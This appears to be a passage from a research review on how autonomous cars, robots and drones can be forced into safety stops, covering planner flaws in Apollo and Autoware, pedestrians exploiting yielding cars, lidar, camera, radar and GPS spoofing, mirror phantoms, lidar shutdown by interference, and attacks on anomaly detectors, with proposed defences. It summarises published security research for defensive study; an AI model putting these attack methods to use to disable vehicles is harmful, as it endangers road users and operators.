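In the third test, a car followed an Apollo vehicle that needed to change lanes. Apollo ignores vehicles more than 2.5 m to the side of the target lane's centre, but half a lane is usually less than 2 m wide, so Apollo can treat a car in the next lane as if it were in the target lane. The Apollo vehicle stayed in its lane and missed its turn. It could plan a new route, but the follower could block that one in the same way.

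The researchers also tested the Autoware flaw in a car park, where they marked out a lane 3.5 m wide and put a cardboard box and a bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car while it recorded lidar data. Autoware detected both objects correctly and ordered a stop in every frame of the recording. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, although no car stopped itself in the test.

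In *Demo*, a short companion paper, Wan, Shen and colleagues simulated the same flaw on a highway exit. The car braked sharply for objects beside the road, and the vehicle behind ran into it.

### Why the rules are hard to loosen

According to Wan and colleagues, only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. In that case, a box off the road keeps the car from passing a blocked spot, and a patch could probably fix the flaw. The other eight come from deliberate caution. Three result from safety margins that are too wide, and five from rules that misjudge what other road users are about to do.

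Shrinking the margins could remedy this, but it could also bring back collisions that the developers may have tuned the existing values to prevent. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that varies with speed, because a slow car needs less room. In the 2.7 m lane, Apollo's car would fit between the boxes if the margin dropped to just under 30 cm on each side, which may be acceptable at walking pace. They leave the design of such a rule to future work, since it would also have to account for the size of the car and the state of the road.

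A variable margin would not help with the parked bicycles or the following car, because the planner measures those distances correctly but misjudges intentions. Tracking how long an object has stayed still could help in those cases. A bicycle that has not moved for a minute is probably parked, but a person who has stood still that long may still step out, so the car would have to creep forward, ready to brake.

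Wan and colleagues also propose detecting the attack itself, for instance from the way objects are placed along the road. This seems less promising, because boxes also line both sides of a street on rubbish collection days, and a car that recognised the pattern would still have to decide whether to drive between them. Using detection to alert a remote assistant would be more realistic.

### Do the flaws persist?

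Apollo's planner can leave a vehicle immobile in ordinary traffic. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of Apollo 7.0, one version later than the last that Wan and colleagues checked. It recorded 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 simulated situations, each with one other vehicle in ordinary traffic, and traced them to 15 causes. Five of the causes produced only immobility and account for 156 of the 520 cases.

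One of these is a deadlock at stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine can remove that wall. If a lane change fails and Apollo recalculates the route just after the car's nose has crossed the line, the software classifies the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stays and the car can't move. In another case, a car waits indefinitely behind a vehicle that has stopped near an intersection, because Apollo forbids all lane changes there. Apollo's documentation describes rerouting as a way out, but Kim and colleagues found that the code doesn't implement it.

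They patched four of the 15 causes, including the deadlock, and saw no side effects. They did not patch the stopped-vehicle cause, which an outsider could reproduce by parking. Kim and colleagues did not retest the nine earlier flaws, and Baidu has since released newer versions, so their work shows that this type of flaw persisted after the 2022 paper, but not whether any of those nine did.

In 2022, Wan and colleagues could still treat planners that learn from data as experimental, and they aimed PlanFuzz at hand-written rules. Many newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path. Such a network has no 0.4 m margin written into its code, but it can still get stuck. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight planners, most of them learned, on 220 simulated routes. The cars stood still for 7 to 48 percent of the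 time, depending on the planner, and the two planners with the lowest driving scores stood still the most. The planner with the highest score was also stationary for a fifth of the time, so standing still is not in itself a sign of a flaw.

In the same paper, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that a popular benchmark had been rewarding planners for standing still. Its comfort score counted seconds without harsh movement, including those when the car was stationary. Across the eight planners, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When the researchers scored comfort by distance driven, the correlation fell to 0.06. Tuning a planner to the old score would therefore have favored stopping.

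Learned planners perform worse in unfamiliar scenes. *Fail2Drive* (2026), another benchmark, pairs each ordinary route with one at the same place that contains something new. According to *BLUE* (2026), the additions include completely blocked roads and irrelevant visual changes, which are the nearest equivalent to a harmless box at the roadside. *AutoAgent0* (2026) quotes an average performance drop of 16.3 percent across seven planners on the altered routes, a figure that covers collisions as well as stalls.

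*AutoAgent0* also offers a remedy, a supervisor that can free a stuck car. It checks each path the planner proposes and, if none is acceptable, tries other manoeuvres such as creeping forward, going around or reversing. This improved the scores of all three planners in the test. But some of the collisions it prevented became stops because it found no manoeuvre it could approve, so a supervisor, like an extra sensor, can also halt a car.

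None of this work on learned planners involves an attacker, so it is still unknown how easily someone could make them stop. The same is true of commercial planners. PlanFuzz needs the source code, so outsiders cannot run it on Waymo's software.

### Playing chicken with a car that always yields

A person can delay a driverless car without exploiting any flaw in its code. They rely on the rule that the car must not hit them, which nobody wants to loosen.

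*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the players are a pedestrian and a car. The table below illustrates the game with invented numbers. Each cell gives the seconds lost by the pedestrian, then by the car. Waiting takes five seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing a thousand.

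| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −5 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

Each player does better by going if the other yields, and by yielding if the other goes. The pedestrian's choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the car will go. The pedestrian loses an average of 1,000 × p seconds by stepping out and 5 seconds by waiting, so stepping out is better only if p is below 0.5 percent.

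Human drivers exceed that threshold without meaning to. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. A driverless car that has room to brake brings p close to zero, so the pedestrian can cross every time. UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, reported that he expected this to slow driverless cars in cities and perhaps hinder their adoption. He also thought it could make neighbourhoods better for people on foot, so a city planner may welcome behaviour that a robotaxi company regards as exploitation.

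One person crossing delays the car by a few seconds, but a steady stream can delay it much longer. If pedestrians arrive at random, λ of them per second, and the car needs a gap of T seconds, its average wait is (e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T. For a five-second gap, the average wait is less than four seconds when one pedestrian arrives every five seconds on average, and more than two minutes when one arrives every second on average. Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem.

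One person can hold the car in place for as long as they like. The pedestrian in the table is trying to save five seconds, but a blocker wants to delay the car and loses little by waiting. The Autopian describes men who kept an occupied Waymo in place by standing in front of it. A blocker may not have to enter the road, because a car that brakes whenever someone lurches towards the road will keep braking for as long as they repeat the movement. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for social driving skills, includes a pedestrian who either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short.

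### What might hold people back

Pedestrians may not trust the car enough to exploit its caution. Millard-Ball noted that his argument assumes they can tell which cars have no human driver, a point The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* also discusses. While both kinds share the road and look alike, pedestrians still have reason to be careful. Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked for this reason, according to a report that Wan and colleagues cite. This protection is weak for today's robotaxis, which people recognise by their roof sensors, and it gets weaker with every safe stop that people see.

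The law is another possible deterrent, but it is uncertain even for people who fence in a car with cones, and someone on a crossing usually has the right to be there. Cameras did not deter everyone who encountered Uber's self-driving cars either. Gizmodo quoted Eric Meyhofer, who ran the company's self-driving unit, as saying, "You're on video but still people do bully them." He described drivers who came up close behind the cars or ignored their right of way at four-way stops. Wan and colleagues found Apollo too cautious in the same two situations.

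Not all hostility towards autonomous cars exploits their caution. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents with Waymo's test cars. People threw rocks, punctured a tyre and in one case pointed a gun, attacks that would have worked equally well on any car. People who swerved towards the cars came closer to forcing a fallback, since they could expect a careful car to brake or move aside.

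Researchers call such behaviour griefing, a video-game term for spoiling someone else's game for fun. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a design problem and proposes principles for vehicles that have to cope with it. General Motors filed for a patent on ways for a car to respond to "adversarial" behaviour by pedestrians and cyclists, according to Accardi in *General Motors Wants To Stop People Being Mean To Autonomous Vehicles*. Any such response depends on telling a griefer from a confused or frightened person, which again requires judging intentions.

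A different approach is to let the car be slightly less predictable. Fox and colleagues developed a model called sequential chicken, which divides the approach to a crossing into squares and turns. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey, describes laboratory experiments in which Camara and colleagues fitted the model to people who played it as a game. On each turn, both players move either one square or two. If both arrive at the crossing point together, each pays a large penalty, and otherwise they lose only time. A computer solves the game backwards from the end: the value of a position with distances y and x to the crossing point is the value of a two-by-two game over the positions that can follow,

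v(y, x, t) = value of the game with entries v(y − a, x − b, t + 1), where a and b are each 1 or 2.

In the solution, both players become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to yield. The car keeps a small chance of going first, which restores the p that a perfectly safe car removes.

No manufacturer could openly program a chance of running someone over. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that a milder penalty, such as the discomfort of a car moving in very close, can work if it comes more often. In the table above, a penalty worth 50 seconds instead of 1,000 would deter the pedestrian if the car imposed it one time in ten. It would be less effective against a blocker, who gains more by staying.

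Soni and Fox tested the model on a small real vehicle that carried a safety operator and moved at no more than 0.2 m per second. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps to slow themselves down. The volunteers became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, the penalty for meeting the car equaled only three seconds of lost time, which is far too little for a real collision but plausible for brief discomfort with a slow machine. Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested moments, but that figure is a poor guide to a real street because the experimenter kept adjusting the car's starting point to produce close contests. The study also did not compare the method with a car that always yields, so it cannot show how much delay the method would save.

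The operator had to make three emergency stops. All three participants said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive if the car had lacked a guaranteed way to stop.

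## False sensor signals that make a vehicle stop

A forced fallback can also start with a false measurement rather than a real object such as a box, bicycle or pedestrian. If a lidar falsely detects a car five metres ahead on an empty road, even a flawless planner will correctly brake.

Spoofing can make a sensor report a phantom object, while jamming keeps it from detecting real ones. Many researchers study jamming as a way to cause crashes, because a car that doesn't detect the jamming may drive into something. Better detection turns some of these crash attacks into forced fallbacks, since a car that detects jamming will slow down or stop.

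### How each sensor can be misled

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo arrives. The distance to the object is d = c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions and combines the results into a three-dimensional set of dots called a point cloud. An attacker who sends a laser pulse of the right wavelength at the right moment adds a false dot at a chosen distance. Enough false dots close together can look like an obstacle and make the car brake. A flood of pulses jams the sensor instead. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, in which false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

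Camera-based driving systems can react to pictures of hazards as if they were real. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla, and the car slowed down. They also made the car stop by showing a stop sign for less than a second in a video advertisement on a roadside screen. Strong or infrared light can also blind a camera or distort its image. A car with a driver can then show a warning and hand over control, but a driverless car has to continue on its other sensors or stop.

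Radar measures distance with radio waves, and a forged echo can add a false object, shift the apparent position of a real one or hide it. Zhang and colleagues describe how a false radar object can make a vehicle brake, stall or change lanes. They also note that radar supports automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. A car that detects jamming of its radar usually switches off adaptive cruise control and shows the driver a message.

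Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound and work only over a few metres, so they matter mainly for parking. Yan, Xu and Liu showed at the DEF CON security conference in 2016 that they could make a Tesla's ultrasonic sensors report an obstacle that wasn't there or miss a real one. A false obstacle triggers only a small fallback, in which a parking car halts or a parked one does not set off.

Satellite positioning depends on faint radio signals, which a nearby transmitter can drown out or imitate. In a gradual attack, the forged signals slowly overpower the genuine ones, so the reported position drifts without a visible jump. Zhang and colleagues mostly discuss how this error leads to wrong routes and cars leaving the road. It could also make a car stop, either because the car can no longer determine its lane and so cannot drive reliably, or because its software wrongly calculates that it has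 left its approved area, and therefore its operational design domain. Self-driving cars have some protection because they also compare lidar data with a detailed map and measure their own motion.

### How sixty false points became a car

Much of the later work on phantom obstacles builds on *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). Others had already put false points into a lidar's output, but it was unclear whether driving software would detect them as an object. Cao and colleagues aimed to make Baidu's Apollo detect an obstacle about five metres ahead on an empty road.

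Crude spoofing never made Apollo's perception software detect an obstacle. In an indoor test on a real lidar, the team could place about 100 false points, of which roughly 60 were stable. They then added false points to lidar recordings from streets in Sunnyvale, California, and ran the software on the result. They replayed the points as measured, moved them to 100 different directions around the car and tried 100 random shapes.

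The false points were too few and covered too narrow an area. They spanned eight degrees, or about 70 cm at five metres, while a real car is much wider and can return a thousand points or more. Apollo divides the ground around the car into a grid, summarises the points in each cell by features such as their number and greatest height, and passes the grid to a neural network that estimates whether each cell belongs to an obstacle. The network did not classify these clusters of false points as an obstacle.

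Cao and colleagues then looked for arrangements of points that the network would accept. They assumed full knowledge of the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain by reverse engineering. For each cell, the network produces a probability o that the cell is part of an obstacle and a confidence score p. The researchers defined a penalty,

L = sum over cells of w × (1 − o × p),

where the weight w is largest near the spot where they wanted the fake obstacle. The more firmly the network believes in an obstacle there, the lower the penalty. A computer then adjusted the position, angle and height of the false cluster to reduce L, within the limits of what the laser equipment could do.

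Ordinary optimisation worked poorly because the search kept getting stuck. Small changes to the cluster made the penalty fluctuate, but over larger distances it was almost flat, so the search had little to guide it. Starting from many positions spread over the target area raised the average attack success rate for clusters of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9 to 43.3 percent. With 60 points, it reached about 75 percent.

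That figure is the share of 300 recorded lidar frames in which Apollo detected a fake obstacle between two and eight metres ahead, so it doesn't measure how many journeys an attacker could interrupt. An arrangement of 60 points that fooled Apollo in one frame also fooled it, on average, in more than 75 percent of the next 15 frames, which span about a second and a half.

One fake vehicle that Apollo detected contained 283 points, of which only 20 were false. The rest were real reflections from the road surface, which the software had merged with the false points because its flat grid discards much of the information about height. Cao and colleagues recommended filtering out the ground reflections first, which requires no new sensor.

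They built two scenarios on this result. In the emergency brake attack, a fake obstacle appears in front of a moving car, which brakes from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. In the freezing attack, a fake obstacle keeps a car that is waiting at a red light from moving when the light turns green. An attacker who keeps the fake obstacle in place can block the junction. Apollo can drive around stationary objects, but by default it needs 15 m of room, and the fake obstacle is closer than that.

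Both driving outcomes occurred only in Apollo's simulator, on version 3.0. The simulator replays recorded sensor data and has no model of the car's physics, so the simulated car follows the planner's output exactly. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide, so a real car would brake hard but probably take longer to stop. The freezing attack would change less on a real street because the target is already stationary, which also makes it easier to aim at.

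### From the simulator to a moving vehicle

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) soon showed that an attacker who cannot inspect the network can achieve the same goal, making the system detect a fake vehicle just ahead.

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when a false echo should arrive. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in a pattern and reject echoes that don't match it. Makers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and the added security was a by-product. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a 2024 study by Sato and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference, tested attacks against these features. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), the features make it harder to inject a chosen pattern of points, but the study also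 found a way to remove objects from the lidar's view without synchronising with the sensor. Phantom obstacles are therefore harder to produce on newer lidars than a loss of view.

Most of these experiments used stationary or slow targets. The follow-up, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025), used a faster car on a private test road. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, at up to 60 km/h while a roadside device tracked the sensor from as far as 110 m away. At 60 km/h, the device could inject about 1,000 points of a false wall when the car was 20 to 30 m away. The braking distance at that speed is about 20 m, so an automated car that treated the wall as real would have had to brake hard. Because a person was driving, this part of the study tested the sensor and not an automated driving decision.

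To test the effect on driving decisions, the team used a small research vehicle controlled by Autoware. Travelling at 15 km/h, the highest speed they could test on that road, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The attack forced a fallback on a real vehicle, but two choices made this easier. The lidar was an older type with a predictable scan, and this version of Autoware found objects by grouping neighbouring points together, without a neural network of the kind that had rejected crude clusters in 2019.

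The same equipment could also hide objects. In a test at 5 km/h, the research vehicle hit an inflatable car that its lidar no longer detected. Sato and colleagues warned makers of Level 3 and Level 4 automated vehicles before publishing, and they accept that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures.

### Mirrors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, attacked lidar using mirrors that cost about $60 in total, without the laser, precise timing and good aim that lidar spoofing needs.

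A mirror can send a lidar pulse on to some other surface, from which it returns by the same route. The sensor assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror, at a distance

d = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to object).

If a mirror is 5 m from the car and reflects a wall 3 m from the mirror, the lidar registers a surface 8 m away in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse towards the sky or along the ground, a real object behind the mirror can vanish from the point cloud, and in one test a traffic cone disappeared completely.

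The researchers tested a Kia Soul controlled by Autoware in a closed car park at 8 km/h. With a small mirror array, Autoware detected an object of unknown type and treated it as an obstacle. With larger arrays, its neural detector classified the phantom as a car, with 65 and then 74 percent confidence. As the car approached a turn, it stopped for the phantom, either well before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it, depending on the mirror's angle. Once stopped, the car keeps the same view of the mirror, so nothing in the scene corrects the mistake.

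This result overcomes one weakness of the false-wall test, because a learned detector accepted the phantom. The attack should also be harder to block in the sensor, because a mirror returns the car's own pulses, while random timing and pulse fingerprints identify light from elsewhere. However, the tests took place at little more than jogging pace and only in clear, dry weather. The paper counts stops among successful attacks, which doesn't measure how often a mirror left beside a road would work.

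The collisions in the paper took place in the CARLA driving simulator. With all three mirror arrangements compared, a car braked from 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The simulation shows that such a crash is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often one would happen because the following vehicle used a basic rule for keeping its distance.

The table separates the kinds of evidence for phantom obstacles.

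| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Apollo software with altered recordings, in simulation | Sudden stop, or frozen at a green light |
| Sato and colleagues | Lidar on a human-driven car, up to 60 km/h | False wall in the sensor data |
| Sato and colleagues | Research vehicle with Autoware, 15 km/h | Stopped while the attack lasted |
| Yahia and colleagues | Car with Autoware, 8 km/h | Stopped for a phantom |
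| Yahia and colleagues | Simulated traffic | Rear-end collision |
| Nassi and colleagues | Production Tesla with a driver | Slowed or stopped |

Only the last row concerns a vehicle that people can buy, and its driver could override the mistake by pressing the accelerator. None of these studies tested a robotaxi in passenger service.

### Phantoms that don't have to be close

Placing a fake object, or phantom, within about five metres of a modern lidar is difficult because a nearby car should return a dense, detailed set of points. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it impractical on much current hardware to trigger hard braking directly with a close phantom. Their survey traces how an error passes from one part of the driving software to the next, which suggests an easier attack. The attacker creates a phantom farther away and makes it appear to move. The tracking software assigns it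 a path, the prediction software extends that path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes for a conflict predicted a few seconds ahead. This avoids the close-range problem, but the attacker has to keep the phantom consistent over many frames.

Zhang and colleagues also propose, but did not test, an attack that would exploit the planner flaws found by Wan and colleagues. If real boxes beside the lane can stop Autoware, false ones might do the same, and an attacker would not have to place or leave anything at the scene. This is plausible because the planner receives only a list of objects, with no information about how they got onto it. The attack would also weaken a common defence, since a check that focuses on objects in the car's path might miss a phantom on the pavement.

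### Making a lidar switch itself off

Some lidars have their own fallbacks. If the motor that sweeps the laser beam fails, the beam may stay on one spot and could injure someone's eyes. Makers therefore include sensors that monitor the lidar's motor, temperature and power supply. The lidar continues with reduced performance after a minor fault and may shut down after a serious one.

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that electromagnetic interference can falsify a lidar's internal sensor readings. The conference slides give two examples. In one, a temperature of 37 °C reads as 150 °C, and the lidar marks its points as invalid. In the other, a motor turning 600 times a minute appears to turn 12 times, and the lidar cuts its power. The shutdown worked on two of the five commercial models in the study, one with a rotating head and one that steers its beam with a tiny mirror.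 Both stayed off after the interference ended, until someone restarted them by hand.

A false wall stops a vehicle only while the attack lasts, but a lidar that needs a manual restart keeps the vehicle out of service until someone restarts it. The experiments tested only lidars, and a whole vehicle's response would depend on its design. The urban shuttle in BSI's example halts when its forward lidar is damaged, so it would presumably also halt if an attack disabled that lidar.

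The immediate shutdown protects people's eyes, so makers should keep it but let the lidar restart itself and run its usual self-test. If the motor is sound, the sensor returns within its normal start-up time and nobody has to travel to the car. Makers could also compare each temperature reading with the previous one, since the inside of a lidar cannot heat up by 113 degrees in an instant.

### Drones

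A drone in flight can't simply stop, so it needs different fallbacks when it loses satellite positioning. If it has a downward-facing camera and enough light, it may be able to hover by tracking the ground. Otherwise it may hold its height and drift, hand control to its pilot, or land. Drones usually return to base when they lose their radio link, but they can't fly home reliably without position data.

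A false position can directly trigger a return or a landing. Many drones have a geofence, a virtual boundary that they may not cross. If forged signals place the drone outside that boundary, it may turn back towards a home point that it can no longer locate correctly. If they place it inside a no-fly zone, it may land at once. Huang and Yang demonstrated such a forced landing on a DJI drone at DEF CON in 2015. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, replaced most of its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, which removed a way for attackers to ground these drones but also a safeguard for airports against careless pilots.

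Drones also depend on tiny motion sensors to stay level. Sound at the right pitch can shake these sensors and produce false readings, although Zhang and colleagues note that the source has to be close and well aimed. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors that respond to different pitches, so one sound is less likely to disturb them all.

### Checking one sensor against another

The standard reply to all these attacks is that a second sensor can reveal the false signal. For instance, a pedestrian projected onto the road has no depth in the lidar data.

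The objection that vehicles combine several sensors is a strong one, and attack researchers have often avoided it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only four had been tested against software that combines sensors. The other 55 may succeed much less often against a vehicle that uses such software. Still, combining sensors does not always prevent an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe one team that fooled a combined camera and lidar system by altering only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that lidar dominated the result, and another that made an object both sensors missed.

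Even when the sensors disagree, the software has to determine which one is right. Yahia and colleagues point out that sensors also disagree when no one is attacking them. At night, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and a rule that discards every object without a matching image would discard this one. A phantom in the lidar data produces much the same mismatch, so the car may brake to be safe. Suppose that hitting a real obstacle is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then brake for a lidar-only object unless the probability that the object is false is at least 99.99 percent, and a camera rarely justifies that much confidence in the dark.

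The defences in these papers often rely on a milder fallback. Yahia and colleagues suggest a monitor that, when sensors conflict, gives the doubtful detection less weight or slows the vehicle until later readings resolve the conflict. Sato and colleagues also recommend slowing down when a lidar is jammed, and they expect jamming to be easy to recognise from its random pattern of points. Both proposals would prevent some crashes and emergency stops, but neither would keep the vehicle at full speed, so an attacker trying to delay it would still partly succeed.

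A defence that restores the missing information would work better. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which showed nothing unusual where the lidar had placed a phantom car, and they took this as confirmation that the object was not real. That inference does not always hold, because a real box or a car parked outside for hours can be as cool as the road. The camera gave more convincing evidence of the mirror itself, which appeared as a cold rectangle against warm asphalt. The team also mentions placing a second lidar elsewhere on the vehicle, where the mirror's reflection may not reach it.

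*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the scene from the full shape of the returning light signal, because the jammed point cloud no longer contains enough information. If such a method becomes reliable, a jammed car could continue with a usable view. Until then, detecting the jamming shows only that the lidar data can't be trusted.

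Physical checks on a single sensor can also help. A real car hides the road behind it, while a thin cluster of false points may leave that road visible to the lidar. Zhang and colleagues include this test among several for impossible shadows, movements or changes over time. It can reject a phantom without confirmation from a camera, which makes it useful at night. It would be less effective against a mirror, which blocks the view behind it as a real object does.

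## Setting off the anomaly detector itself

Checks for impossible shadows or disagreeing sensors need a rule for how large a mismatch must be before the vehicle reacts. An anomaly detector supplies this rule by giving each input a score and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the vehicle stops on an alarm, an attacker can stop it by pushing the score past the threshold, without making the vehicle perceive an obstacle.

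### How a detector decides

One kind of detector predicts what each sensor should report next and measures how far the actual reading is from the prediction. Engineers call this difference a residual. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, based such a detector on two equations:

x(k) = f(x(k − 1), u(k − 1)) + noise

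z(k) = h(x(k)) + noise

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and heading, u is the command to its motors, and z is the set of sensor readings. The first equation predicts the new state from the old state and the command. The second predicts the sensor readings from the new state. If the last command should have moved the robot 10 cm and one sensor measures 2 m, that sensor's residual is 1.9 m.

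The detector tests several hypotheses about which sensors are uncorrupted and selects the one that best fits the readings. A simple majority vote would fail if someone corrupted two of three sensors in the same way. In 20 experiments on a small wheeled robot, the rates of false positives and missed attacks both averaged below 1 percent, and the delay before an alarm averaged at most 0.4 seconds. At least one of the robot's three sensors had to be uncorrupted.

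A camera image is too complex to predict in this way, so a second kind of detector computes an out-of-distribution score, which measures how far an input departs from the software's training data. The simplest version uses the image classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 99 percent, the detector treats the image as familiar. If the classifier spreads the probability evenly over all its sign categories, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data.

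Both kinds need a threshold. Suppose a delivery robot compares its satellite position with its predicted position ten times a second. Without an attack, the difference between them, called the residual, follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 m. An attacker then shifts the satellite position by 4 m.

| Threshold | False alarms without an attack | Chance that one check detects the shift |
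|---|---|---|
| 2 m | About 1,640 an hour | 98% |
| 3 m | About 97 an hour | 84% |
| 4 m | About 2 an hour | 50% |
| 5 m | One in two days | 16% |

No threshold in the table is good on both counts, so designers often require several suspicious readings before an alarm. If the robot in the example needs three in a row above 3 m, and the random errors are independent, it will have a false alarm only about once in 1,400 hours.

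### Evading a detector and triggering it

It is easier for an attacker to stop the robot than to lead it astray. Leading it astray means doing harm while keeping the residual low. Under the three-in-a-row rule, a 1 m shift would go unnoticed for more than two hours on average, but it may be too small to achieve much. To stop the robot, the attacker only has to set off the alarm, and any shift well above the threshold will do, in any direction. A 6 m shift that lasts for three checks sets off the alarm more than 99 percent of the time.

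A more sensitive detector hinders the first attacker but helps the second. With a threshold of 2 m, the robot would detect the 1 m shift within about half a minute. But random errors would cause about three false alarms an hour, and 5 m would now be as effective as 6 m for an attacker who wants to stop the robot.

A published false-alarm rate is of little use for judging this risk if the testers measured it without an adversary. It measures how often random errors cross the threshold, and a 6 m error may almost never happen by chance even though a person with a transmitter can produce one at will.

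Experiments that include attacks can also mislead. In the tests of Guo and colleagues, an alarm about a spoofed sensor counts as a correct detection, because someone is interfering with the sensor. But if the robot stops at every alarm, an attacker who wants to stop it will succeed every time against a flawless detector. Availability therefore depends as much on how the robot responds to an alarm as on the detector's accuracy.

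### Real anomalies and altered inputs

A person can set off a detector by creating a real anomaly, for example by filling the street with smoke or hanging a cloth over a camera. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives fog as an example of an unfamiliar input for which a self-driving car should slow down. Smoke affects the camera in much the same way, so the car should slow down for it too, even if an attacker made it. A better detector would only detect the smoke sooner, but a sensor that works in smoke could let the car continue.

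An attacker can also alter a normal input so slightly that a person would see no difference, but the detector rejects it. A better detector can help here, because the right response is to accept the input.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a stop sign that a detector wrongly rejects after such an alteration. The danger in this example is that the car ignores the sign and drives on. If the designers had instead told the car to stop whenever it cannot identify a sign, the same alteration would force a fallback.

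### Normal images that detectors reject

Early research on attacking these detectors focused on evasion. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered abnormal images to pass as normal. Detectors that caught close to 85 percent of the unaltered abnormal images missed up to 99.8 percent of the altered ones. The study did not test whether someone could get normal images rejected, and Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to test this.

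Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used six other collections as abnormal images. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its brightness range, too little for a person to see. These changes made the best existing detector almost useless. To accept 95 percent of the normal images, it also had to accept 4.17 percent of the abnormal ones before the changes and 99.02 percent afterward.

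These figures combine both attacks, because the researchers altered normal and abnormal images at the same time. The figures also depend on the images used. With a classifier for German traffic signs, the same measure rose only from 0.02 to 14.14 percent for the same detector. ALOE, a method Chen and colleagues developed that trains on altered images of both kinds, kept it to 0.66 percent. This is encouraging for vehicles, although the abnormal images were photographs and textures that look nothing like a sign.

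Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the two attacks separately. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50. The table gives their results with normal images from CIFAR-10 and abnormal images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different subjects. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range.

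| Detector | No attack | Abnormal images altered to pass | Normal images altered to be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no protection | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ATOM, trained to resist evasion | 91.4 | 49.8 | 3.3 |
| HALO, trained to resist both | 83.4 | 67.5 | 66.9 |

ATOM's training gave it some protection against evasion but almost none against forced rejection. The difference was even larger when the abnormal images were handwritten digits, with ATOM scoring 89.2 under evasion and 4.9 under forced rejection. A vehicle maker who reads that a detector is robust should therefore ask which attack the testers used.

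HALO resists both attacks because its training includes altered images of both kinds. But without an attack, it performs worse than the other two detectors, so a maker who adopts it accepts more false alarms or more missed anomalies. Even then, a score of 66.9 is closer to random guessing than to a perfect score.

When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool only the classifier, the detectors rejected between 4 and 13 percent of them, not far from the 5 percent of unaltered images they rejected at the same setting. An attacker who wants a rejection therefore has to target the detector itself, at least if it is of this type.

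Newer detectors may be easier to set off because they check for signs of tampering. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a score based on whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. Against an attack on the classifier alone, this score separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 73 to 83 percent, depending on attack strength. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of only 2 to 37 percent, because the attack caused the network to give its wrong answers very high confidence.

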